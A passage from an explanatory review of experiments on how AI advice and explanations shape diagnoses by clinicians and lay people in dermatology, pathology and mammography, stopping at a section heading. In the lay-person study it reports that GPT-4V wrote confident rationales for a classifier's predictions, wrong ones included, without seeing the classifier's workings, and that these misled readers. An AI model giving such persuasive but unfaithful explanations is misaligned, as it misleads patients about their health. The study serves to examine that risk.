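Showing participants the AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and showing them earlier readers' choices also helped. A single probability of cancer did not help, since it is little use to someone choosing among seven diagnoses. Similar images did not help either, though they should have been more useful because participants could compare the spot with confirmed cases. The comparison took effort. Participants took an average of 16.5 seconds to look at the images, compared with 4.6 for the seven probabilities, and enlarged fewer images as the test went on. In *Human and artificial intelligence make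 a great team*, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler attribute this to mental laziness.

Experience affected how much the AI influenced people's diagnoses. The least experienced participants changed their diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for experts. Experts gained 13.4 points when they had been unsure and nothing when they had been confident, with confidence inferred from how quickly they had answered. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar pattern among 41 clinicians who saw probabilities from PanDerm, a newer model. Accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent.

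Tschandl's team then gave 155 participants faulty advice. They took images that the AI had diagnosed correctly and switched its probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked highest. Genuine probabilities had raised participants' accuracy by a median of 9.5 points, but the faulty ones lowered it by 6.3. Every experience group was vulnerable, including people with more than ten years of practice.

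That loss may be larger or smaller with a real model's mistakes. The faulty probabilities were shown for images the AI had originally diagnosed correctly. These images may have been fairly easy, which gave participants more correct answers to lose, but a random wrong diagnosis should also be easier to reject than a real model's mistake. Nobody saw an explanation with the faulty probabilities, so the experiment shows that a prediction alone can mislead experts, but not whether an explanation would have protected them.

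The team had more success using explanations to teach. Grad-CAM heatmaps showed that the skin around a spot influenced the network more when it predicted actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous. The researchers suspected that people missed this clue because they looked only at the spot, so they taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage. The students' accuracy on these keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Overall accuracy rose by about 4 points, nearly all of it from the keratoses, which made up 6 of the 25 test images. The teaching probably caused this gain, since practice alone would probably have improved the other diagnoses as well. As with the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, it was researchers with time to study the model who learned from it.

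### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

Tirtha Chanda and colleagues tried to remove the guesswork from interpreting heatmaps. Their system looks for features that dermatologists use to tell melanoma from an ordinary mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features, then names and outlines them. The team trained it on 3,611 images annotated by 14 dermatologists, and its balanced accuracy was 81%.

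In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, 116 clinicians worked first without AI, then with the system's predictions, and finally with its predictions and explanations.

| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI, all cases | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
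| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Explanations significantly increased clinicians' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses, but the further gain in accuracy was not significant. Agreement with wrong predictions rose by 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9), which could be due to chance. Even at the favourable end of the interval, clinicians would have accepted only about one fewer wrong prediction in a hundred, so any reduction was probably much smaller than supporters of explanations hope for.

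Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier, gained slightly more from the explanations (correlation 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with the plain prediction and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. This makes sense if the explanations name features that only experienced clinicians can find. However, the correlation is weak, and clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

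A later experiment did find a significant gain. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and an improved version of the system. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added. The difference amounts to just under half an image per dermatologist. They had already seen the same images in the earlier phase, so a second look may account for some or all of the gain. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

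The researchers also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that their gaze settled on more points when they disagreed with the AI or when the mole was complex, which the team interprets as greater mental effort. The dermatologists therefore seem to have checked most carefully when they already had a reason to doubt the advice. An explanation would be more valuable if it prompted a check when the dermatologist and the AI agreed on the wrong answer.

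### How written explanations affected lay people

Neither of Chanda's experiments included patients, who increasingly ask AI about their skin themselves. Xuhai "Orson" Xu led a study that compared lay people with physicians, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, 4 August 2026). The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), gives the detailed figures. Its main results match those Xu gave in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI).

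The lay participants were 623 adults with no medical background. After a short tutorial, each judged whether 12 moles were melanomas or harmless. The team had trained an image classifier for the task and chose the images so that it was right on 10 of the 12. Everyone who saw AI advice got the prediction and a confidence score. One group saw only these, and the others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images or a short written explanation.

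GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, wrote the explanations for the network's diagnoses. The researchers told it what the network had predicted and asked it for the reasons, even when the prediction was wrong. GPT-4V saw the photograph but not the network's calculations, so its explanations could match those calculations only by chance.

The table shows how much each display changed lay people's accuracy, in percentage points.

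| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if some displays simply persuaded more people to follow the AI.

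With p again as the AI's accuracy, the written explanation gives better results than the bare prediction when

13.4p − 21.1(1 − p) > 8.6p − 14.6(1 − p),

which simplifies to 4.8p > 6.5(1 − p), or p above about 58%. At 58%, though, lay people would do better with no AI at all. On the same figures, the bare prediction helps them only if the AI is right more than 63% of the time, and the written explanation only above 61%. So whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth showing, the written explanation leads to more correct answers.

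If the AI is right on 833 of 1,000 moles, as in the experiment, lay people given written explanations would get about 40 more of those 833 right than people given only the AI's prediction. They would also get about 11 more wrong among the other 167, where the AI is wrong.

The 58% estimate is imprecise. Written explanations significantly widened the gap between results with right and wrong advice (P = 0.035), but neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was significant on its own. If the extra loss were 13.7 points, the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval, and the extra gain stayed the same, the threshold would be about 74%.

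The calculation also gives false alarms and missed cancers equal weight. Across all displays, AI advice raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not significant. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from fewer false alarms. If one person dismisses a melanoma as harmless because of a written explanation, the harm could easily outweigh that of several needless visits to a doctor.

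Lay people had trouble telling good explanations from bad ones. Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was poor, written text still improved lay people's accuracy by about 11 points more than heatmaps did and 9 points more than similar images. Explanations were rarely poor because of invented details. In one case, the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves. Harmless moles can be lopsided too, so Kayser and colleagues would call this explanation "misleading".

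The instructions to GPT-4V may have made this worse. The researchers told it to give only short reasons for the diagnosis, and they acknowledge that this may have encouraged a confident tone. A model that also had to give the evidence against a diagnosis might mislead fewer people, though this experiment did not test that.

### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu's team gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. Each physician saw 12 photographs, with no medical history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each one. Most cases were eczema, Lyme disease, a rash called pityriasis rosea or a lymphoma of the skin. A different network supplied the predictions and was right on about 79% of the cases the physicians saw.

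Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 points to 33.0%. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with heatmaps, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written explanations. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the study, Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. But the 8.1-point difference between the prediction alone and written explanations was not statistically significant, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4 points in favour of the explanations to 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone. When the right diagnosis could be anywhere in the physicians' top three, the gain was largest with heatmaps.

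Xu and colleagues claim that physicians resisted the AI's errors, since wrong advice changed their accuracy by no more than about 2 points with any display. They describe medical expertise as a "cognitive firewall" that lets physicians check an explanation against what they already know.

This is hard to establish because the physicians started at 11.5% accuracy and so couldn't lose more than 11.5 percentage points. Lay people started at about 70% and lost 21 points with written explanations, or roughly 30% of their correct answers. If physicians had lost the same proportion, their accuracy would have fallen by only about 3.5 points.

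The experiment could hardly have detected a loss that small. Only physicians who diagnosed before seeing the AI's suggestion had an unaided answer that it could change from right to wrong. Each display had about 19 such physicians, who together saw about 48 wrong suggestions. At an unaided accuracy of 11.5%, they would have diagnosed only five or six of those cases correctly by themselves. The number may have been even lower if the cases the network got wrong were also hard for people.

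Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether the physicians followed wrong advice. Suppose a doctor wrongly diagnoses a rash as ringworm, then switches to eczema because the AI suggests it, and that is wrong too. Her accuracy hasn't changed, but she has accepted the AI's mistake and might now prescribe a different treatment. To measure resistance, the researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. They would need to interpret that count carefully, because a doctor who can list three diagnoses can add the AI's suggestion without giving up her own.

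The physicians also did not follow much of the AI's correct advice. If they had copied the AI every time, about 79% of their first answers would have been right, but only 33.0% were. Even counting all three of their diagnoses, they were right on about 60% of cases. Doctors who often disregard an AI will avoid some of its errors without recognising them.

The physicians and 320 medical students diagnosed the same kinds of cases, so comparing them avoids the difference between the two tasks. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every case that the AI got wrong. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

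This definition doesn't separate deferring to the AI from not knowing the diagnosis. A physician who never looked at the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both cases with wrong suggestions 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and count as deferential. A lay person who ignored the AI and guessed at random between melanoma and harmless would count as deferential 25% of the time, compared with 4% for someone who was right on 80% of moles. The measure therefore partly guarantees another of the study's findings, that deferential people were less accurate before they saw any advice.

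Expertise may still protect doctors against faulty AI advice, but an experiment could show this only if the doctors were good at the task. The experts in Tschandl's study were good at it, and faulty probabilities still made them less accurate. GPT-4's step-by-step rationales also did not make radiologists better at rejecting its wrong diagnoses.

Written explanations did seem to have one benefit for physicians, whose confidence was more closely correlated with their accuracy (0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). This seemed to hold even when the AI was wrong. A doctor who knows when she is likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, which may matter more in primary care than identifying the rash correctly.

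### Seeing the AI's answer first

In each of Xu's experiments, half of the participants made a diagnosis from the image alone, then saw the AI's advice and answered again. The other half saw the image and the advice together and gave an answer. The researchers then hid the advice and asked this second group to reconsider, so that both groups made two decisions.

People who saw the AI first gave better first answers because they had help and the others did not. The accuracy of second answers did not differ significantly between the two orders. Among lay people, those who had diagnosed alone first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who had seen the AI first. Among physicians, they were 2.0 points less accurate, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect of several points in either direction.

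The case against showing the AI's advice first depends on the deferential share instead. Among lay people, it was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19.0 points, with written explanations. The researchers conclude that early advice anchors people's judgement, and Columbia DBMI's article says clinicians became "noticeably more likely to defer". But the increase among lay people was not significant after adjustment, and the preprint's supplementary analysis found no significant difference among physicians. Since so many physicians would count as deferential without following any advice, the 19-point figure is weak evidence of anchoring.

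Having the doctor diagnose first, unaided, also lets the hospital see which errors the AI introduced, and it may help her in court, as it did the radiologist before the mock jurors. Xu and Ghassemi's team favour this order, and Zewe describes a version in which the AI suggests other conditions after the doctor enters a diagnosis. That might help her use more of the correct advice that the physicians in this study did not follow, though each case would take longer.

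### Skin tone

Doctors often diagnose skin disease less accurately on dark skin, and AI can inherit the same weakness. *Man, Machine, or Both* (2026), a commentary on dermoscopy, notes that public image collections contain far too few pictures of darker skin. When the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI skin-cancer detector for primary care in 2024, it warned that there was little evidence of how well the device found cancer in darker skin.

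Whether AI advice narrows or widens the gap depends on the AI's own gap and how much clinicians rely on it. If they adopt its answer in a share r of cases, whatever the patient's skin tone, then

new gap = (1 − r) × clinicians' gap + r × AI's gap.

Xu's team trained its networks with methods that penalise differences between skin tones, which cut the network's gap in balanced accuracy for moles from 9.1 points to 2.1. If clinicians were 4 points less accurate on dark skin and adopted the AI's answer half the time, their gap would shrink to about 3 points with the fairer network but grow to about 6.5 with the ordinary one.

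In the experiments, the gap between light and dark skin fell from 3.3 points to 1.7 among lay people and from 4.6 to 2.9 among physicians. The formula predicts a fall, but these may be due to chance, since the preprint's direct tests of whether AI advice changed the gap were not significant for either group.

Xu and colleagues compare their results with an experiment that Matthew Groh, one of their co-authors, published with others in 2024. Groh's team gave primary care physicians one of two deep-learning systems. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between skin tones narrowed with a system that was right 84% of the time and widened with one that was right 47% of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors accept wrong predictions more readily in hard cases, and that doctors often find images of dark skin hard. If so, r varies between patients, and an inaccurate AI does the most harm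 in cases where clinicians are least able to correct it.

The network that Xu's physicians used appeared to be right on about 79% of cases because the researchers had selected the images. In the team's own tests, it recognised the four main diseases 48% of the time on average (49% on light skin and 43% on dark). That is much closer to the accuracy of the weaker of Groh's two systems, so the gap could widen in a clinic that installed this network.

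## Overlays and confidence cues in pathology

A pathologist diagnoses disease from thin slices of tissue, usually stained so that the cell nuclei look blue and the rest pink. On a digitised slide she looks over the whole slice at low magnification, then zooms in on anything abnormal to check the shape and arrangement of the cells. At a common scanning resolution of 0.25 micrometres per pixel, a slice 15 millimetres square produces an image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels. Most models can't process an image that large at once, so developers cut it into tiles, nearly 14,000 of them if each tile is 512 by 512 pixels.

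A small cluster of cancer cells may occupy only one of those tiles, so an overlay that points to it can save a long search. The pathologist can then judge the cells herself, so it hardly matters how the model found them. But she may skip areas the overlay leaves blank or accept a wrong mark. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, cite an experiment in which experts labelling dividing cells failed to reject many deliberately false labels.

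Overlays are less useful for justifying a diagnosis than for locating a tumour. If a pathologist already knows where the tumour is and has to decide what kind it is, an overlay on the tumour tells her very little. *Explainable AI*, a set of lecture slides from Masaryk University, notes that the same region can light up for several diagnoses. An overlay may still show that a model relied on something irrelevant, and *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* gives the examples of a tissue fold and a scanner artefact.

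### A liver-cancer assistant

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested an assistant that distinguishes hepatocellular carcinoma from cholangiocarcinoma, the two most common cancers that start in the liver. The diagnosis affects treatment because a liver transplant is a common treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma. The model was a DenseNet, an older type of image network, trained on tiles from only 20 slides.

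Eleven pathologists at Stanford diagnosed 80 slides twice, at least two weeks apart, once with the assistant and once without. When using the assistant, they uploaded a region of tumour they had selected, about half a millimetre across. The assistant returned a probability for each cancer and heatmaps of the areas most consistent with each. Because the pathologists had finished searching before they saw an overlay, it could help only with justification.

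The pathologists' average accuracy was 89.8% without the assistant and 91.4% with it, but the difference was not significant. Kiani and colleagues found a significant improvement among nine of the eleven pathologists, after excluding two who didn't fit their categories of experience. But those two had the highest average accuracy without the assistant, and their average fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with it, so the result for the other nine overstates the assistant's benefit.

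The average combines two large, opposite effects. The assistant multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the model was right and cut them to about a quarter when the model was wrong. A pathologist who diagnoses 80% of slides correctly alone would get about 94% right with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The effects held at every level of experience, and among specialists in this field.

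| Pathologists' accuracy | No assistant, all slides | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours that still resemble normal tissue (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |
| Tumours that barely do (grade 3) | 76% | 94.7% | 31.0% |

The assistant seems to have influenced pathologists most on the hardest tumours, where they most needed help and were least able to check it. The grade 3 figures are uncertain because the published confidence intervals imply that only ten slides were grade 3. The slides the model got wrong may also have been harder for people. Even so, the published figures imply that about 60 of the 76 mistakes pathologists made with the assistant came from the one-sixth of readings in which it was wrong.

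Everyone who used the assistant saw both the probabilities and the heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps reduced the harm from wrong advice, increased it or made no difference. It shows only that wrong advice still caused harm when the heatmaps were displayed.

### What pathologists like to see

Theodore Evans and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation in *The explainability paradox* (2022). Their example was software that measures Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells, whose level helps to show how fast a tumour is growing. As *Explainable AI* describes the study, 25 people who work in pathology, 12 of them consultants, evaluated five kinds of explanation:

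- a heatmap
- the influence of named features, such as a type of tissue
- a typical example of each class
- an altered image that would have changed the result
- a score for how far to trust the result.

They clearly preferred visual explanations. These are quick to take in but can mislead. An altered image may contain changes that never occur in real tissue. A typical example may be similar to the patient's tissue by the model's calculations but look different to a pathologist.

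Plass, Kargl and colleagues, including Evans, write in their review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023) that a better understanding of algorithms' decisions is essential to avoiding mistakes. Pathologists' preferences can't show whether a display gives them that understanding. Kayser's participants, for example, ranked written explanations first even though these had misled them.

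### Estimating tumour cells against the clock

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in the sample are cancerous. If too few are, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 experts, 25 of them pathologists, to make this estimate for 20 tissue images. More than half of the experts had over 15 years' experience. The participants first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. These images blurred after three-quarters of the time, but participants could still answer once the countdown ended.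 The AI was a real cell detector that the team had trained on breast-cancer images. It was very accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI. The researchers also used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, and counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side as the true value. Experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a change that could affect whether a sample was fit for testing. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these estimates and introduced one in 38.

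Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, with experts abandoning a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one in 38 out of 560 cases. This rate understates how readily experts deferred to the AI, because the 560 include cases where the expert started out wrong or the AI was right, so the mistake was impossible. If it was possible in only 150 cases, for example, the experts made it in about a quarter of them.

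However, the AI may not have caused all 38 changes. An expert who estimates 27% one week could easily say 23% two weeks later without any advice. The experiment didn't include a second unaided round, which would have shown how often that happens.

The countdown made experts rely more on the AI. On a scale where 0 means ignoring its estimate and 1 means adopting it completely, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant difference. The effect was small in practice. In the team's regressions, if the AI's estimate was 20 points higher, the expert's final answer was about 8 points higher without the countdown and nearly 10 points higher with it.

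There is less evidence that time pressure caused more mistakes. Experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, but with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a rate 50% higher. When experts made this mistake, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but the errors varied so much that the difference between two groups of 19 could well be due to chance. A countdown on each image also doesn't reproduce the pressure of a working day well, because that pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

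Experts seemed to tell good advice from bad to some extent. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of that difference may come from looking at the image again, because a better second look moves an expert towards the truth, and so towards the AI's estimate when that is nearly right. More experienced participants relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

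All of these mistakes happened with explanations available. The screen showed the tumour cell and the normal cell that the AI had identified most confidently, and participants could switch on coloured dots that marked every cell it had classified as either type. The dots reflected the AI's calculation more faithfully than most heatmaps do, because the AI calculated its percentage from those detections. If it had mistaken immune cells for cancer, an expert could have seen the wrong colour on them. But nobody can check hundreds of dots in ten seconds, and even without a time limit, checking them would take much of the time that estimating by eye is meant to save. Nobody saw the AI's estimate without the explanations, so it is unclear whether the dots prevented some mistakes or caused some by making the AI look more trustworthy.

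Explanations are least likely to prompt a check when the AI and the expert make the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues analysed this problem separately, using cases in which an expert's first estimate was wrong. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 in the final answer when it was close to the expert's and wrong in the same direction, compared with 0.43 when it was far from the expert's. They take this as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But when the two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell which one the final answer follows, which makes the comparison less reliable. The countdown seemed to weaken the effect, contrary to the team's expectation.

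### Flagging unreliable results

A confidence cue could show a pathologist which results to check, so that she needn't check them all. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tried this on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022). Their AI used ensembles of image networks trained on biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. Conformal prediction lists every diagnosis it can't exclude at a chosen level of confidence, here 99.9%. When the list contained both "benign" and "cancer", the system flagged the biopsy for a person to read.

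| Biopsies | Errors by the AI alone | Errors with conformal prediction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same laboratory and scanners as in training (794) | 14 (2%) | 1 (0.1%) | 175 (22%) |
| Rare or misleading tissue (179) | 44 (25%) | 3 (2%) | 143 (80%) |

The second row is encouraging because the system withheld an answer on most of the tissue it had rarely or never encountered. But the 2% makes the result look better than it is, because the system gave a definite answer for only 36 of these biopsies, and 3 of those answers (about 8%) were wrong. At the chosen setting, it should have made about one error per thousand biopsies. Two of the three errors involved Cowper's glands, normal tissue that can look like cancer.

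The promised error rate also did not hold when the biopsies came from a different scanner or laboratory, a weakness that Kompa and colleagues had acknowledged. But Olsson and colleagues could detect such a change by comparing the system's results on new biopsies with its earlier ones. They needed 49 biopsies to detect a new scanner, and 10 or 12 when both the laboratory and scanner were new. A hospital could run this check before relying on the software.

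Conformal prediction gave less definite results for cancer aggressiveness, which pathologists grade from 1 to 5. At a confidence level of 67%, it gave a single correct grade for 49% of cancers, several possible grades for 20%, and missed the reference grade or gave no grade for the rest. Experts also disagree about grades. When 23 specialists graded the same 87 biopsies, the system's lists included 65% of their individual grades. A list of two neighbouring grades may therefore convey the uncertainty more accurately than a single grade.

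Dolezal, Srisuwananukorn and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology*, tested a model that distinguishes two types of lung cancer, withholding its predictions when uncertainty was high. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, running an Xception image network 30 times on each tile to measure how much its predictions varied. They set the cut-off using only the training data, as a developer would have to do before selling a product. On slides from other institutions, the model was right for 85.3% of all patients and 97.5% of those with high-confidence predictions. On slides from the Mayo Clinic, the corresponding figures were 94.1% and 100%. Across the study's lung-cancer data, the method withheld roughly a quarter of the model's predictions.

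Dolezal and colleagues also gave the model 4,015 slides of other cancers, so neither of its two possible answers could be right. It withheld 78.5% of its predictions but confidently assigned the other 862 slides to one of the two types. A pathologist who had learned to trust its confident answers would have no warning that these were wrong.

Neither study tested pathologists using these cues. Two pathologists reviewed tiles for Dolezal's team and found that those the model was confident about mostly showed clear signs of one cancer, while many of the uncertain ones were ambiguous or contained hardly any tumour. This supports the uncertainty measure but doesn't show how pathologists would use it. Olsson and colleagues calculated how well people and AI might do together by assuming that an expert would read the flagged biopsies as accurately as usual. That assumption needs testing, because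 when the Michigan team withheld wrong predictions from hospital clinicians, the clinicians missed more patients who needed treatment than those working without AI did.

Kiani's pathologists saw the model's probabilities, but no group saw its diagnosis without them. *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a review that discusses Kiani's experiment, notes that little prospective research in pathology has examined confidence thresholds or users' behaviour.

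### Newer slide-reading models

Recent systems build on foundation models, which learn general features from very large collections of slides before developers adapt them to particular tasks. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) tested one called BRAVE on breast tissue taken before, during and after surgery. Pathologists read each case with and without its help, four weeks apart, producing 3,824 readings in total. They performed better, felt more confident and worked faster when they had the AI's probability and a heatmap. As in Kiani's experiment, the two displays appeared together, so the results don't show the effect of either one alone.

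In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read 658 cases with and without PulmoFoundation, a model for lung disease. With the model, their accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points and their confidence by 9.0%, and they took 18.3% less time. These gains are larger than those from the liver-cancer assistant, which suggests that a better model helps more. But one would also expect higher confidence and faster reading from people who check less.

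Agreement among the eight pathologists also rose, from 0.55 to 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Laboratories usually welcome this, because a patient's diagnosis shouldn't depend on who reads the slide. But agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when pathologists use AI, because they may all accept the same wrong suggestion. A colleague giving a second opinion is also less likely to catch the mistake after seeing the same suggestion.

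Other developers are adding written reasons to their assistants' diagnoses. *TeamPath* (2025) describes an assistant designed to give the reasoning for its diagnosis. *DALPHIN* (2026) compares pathology assistants with pathologists on the same cases. Such a comparison can show whether assistants or pathologists diagnose better alone, but not whether written reasons help a pathologist catch an assistant's mistakes.

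## Malignancy scores in screening mammography

Screening radiologists read breast X-rays of women who mostly have no symptoms and no cancer. In a large Swedish trial, doctors found breast cancer in about seven or eight of every 1,000 women, either at screening or in the following two years. Radiologists read perhaps 50 examinations an hour. If an AI system scores each examination for cancer risk, the score can affect how suspicious a radiologist is when she starts and how long she looks.

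European programmes normally use **double reading**, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree or are unsure, a consensus meeting can decide whether to **recall** the woman (ask her back for further tests). A recall that finds no cancer is a false positive. An **interval cancer** is a cancer diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Some interval cancers are new, but 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram, according to research cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so programmes use their frequency to judge how well screening works.

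### What a score of 10 means

Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scores examinations from 1 to 10. The company set the levels so that each would contain about a tenth of screening examinations. A score of 10 therefore means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth, but it does not directly measure the probability of cancer.

In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023) ran version 1.7.0, since superseded, on mammograms from 2010 to 2018. Radiologists had read the images years earlier without seeing any scores.

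| | Scored 1 | Scored 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers (1,254) | 2.1% | 79.9% |
| Cancers found at screening (949) | 0.3% | 92.7% |
| Interval cancers (305) | 7.5% | 40.0% |
| Examinations without cancer (12,642) | 23.9% | 9.1% |

Nearly half of the examinations that scored 10 came from women with cancer, but only because the researchers had included about one woman with cancer for every ten healthy women. If 8 women in 1,000 had cancer, as in ordinary screening, about 6 women with cancer and 90 without it would score 10, so a woman with that score would have roughly a 1 in 15 chance of cancer. A woman with a score of 1 would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance.

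A radiologist who trusts low scores will nearly always be right, which makes it hard for her to learn when they are wrong. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year, she will see a cancer with a score of 1 about once a year, and if she misses it, she may not find out until much later.

### Why the older marks disappointed

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), dates from the 1990s. It spread widely in the United States after regulators approved it and insurers began paying for it. Pesapane writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit.

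Lång and colleagues cite one study in which clinics detected more in situ cancers after introducing CAD, with the rate rising from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do so. The rise could be due to chance, and detection of invasive cancers did not increase. CAD also produced more false positives and raised costs. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, partly blames how radiologists read mammograms with the software.

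### Deliberately wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* reports a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories in BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that an AI system had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

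| Radiologists' accuracy | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, perhaps because all three groups relied on it. Experience helped when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists then chose the wrong category more often than the right one. The inexperienced group was especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, which in practice could lead to unnecessary tests.

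The figures don't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion. The 12 mammograms may have been harder than the rest, and an answer one category off counted as wrong even if it would not have changed the woman's care. The system also displayed a heatmap, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), but it evidently did not prevent these mistakes. Dratsch suggested showing radiologists how confident the system is.

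Pesapane and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reduce such mistakes, and their results were among the most favourable to heatmaps in any medical experiment. AuntMinnieEurope's report on the study, *AI can mislead radiologists*, does not name the AI system. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first alone, then with the AI's suggested category, and finally with the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's categories up or down by one. The radiologists saw some suggestions before making their own reading and others after.

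| Mistakes on altered categories | Category alone | Category and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong category when it came first | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Dropped a correct reading when it came second | 33.9% | 17.2% |

Heatmaps might not halve such mistakes in practice, for several reasons. The radiologists saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms twice. The study's adjusted odds ratio of 0.56 implies a smaller fall, from 36% to about 24%. The researchers also seem to have altered only the categories, leaving the heatmaps as the model produced them. If so, a heatmap could contradict the false category beside it. When a real model makes a mistake, its heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation and is less likely to reveal the mistake.

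Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before looking at the AI's. In his experiment, mistakes occurred about equally often whichever reading came first, although the two error rates measure slightly different things.

### Where radiologists look

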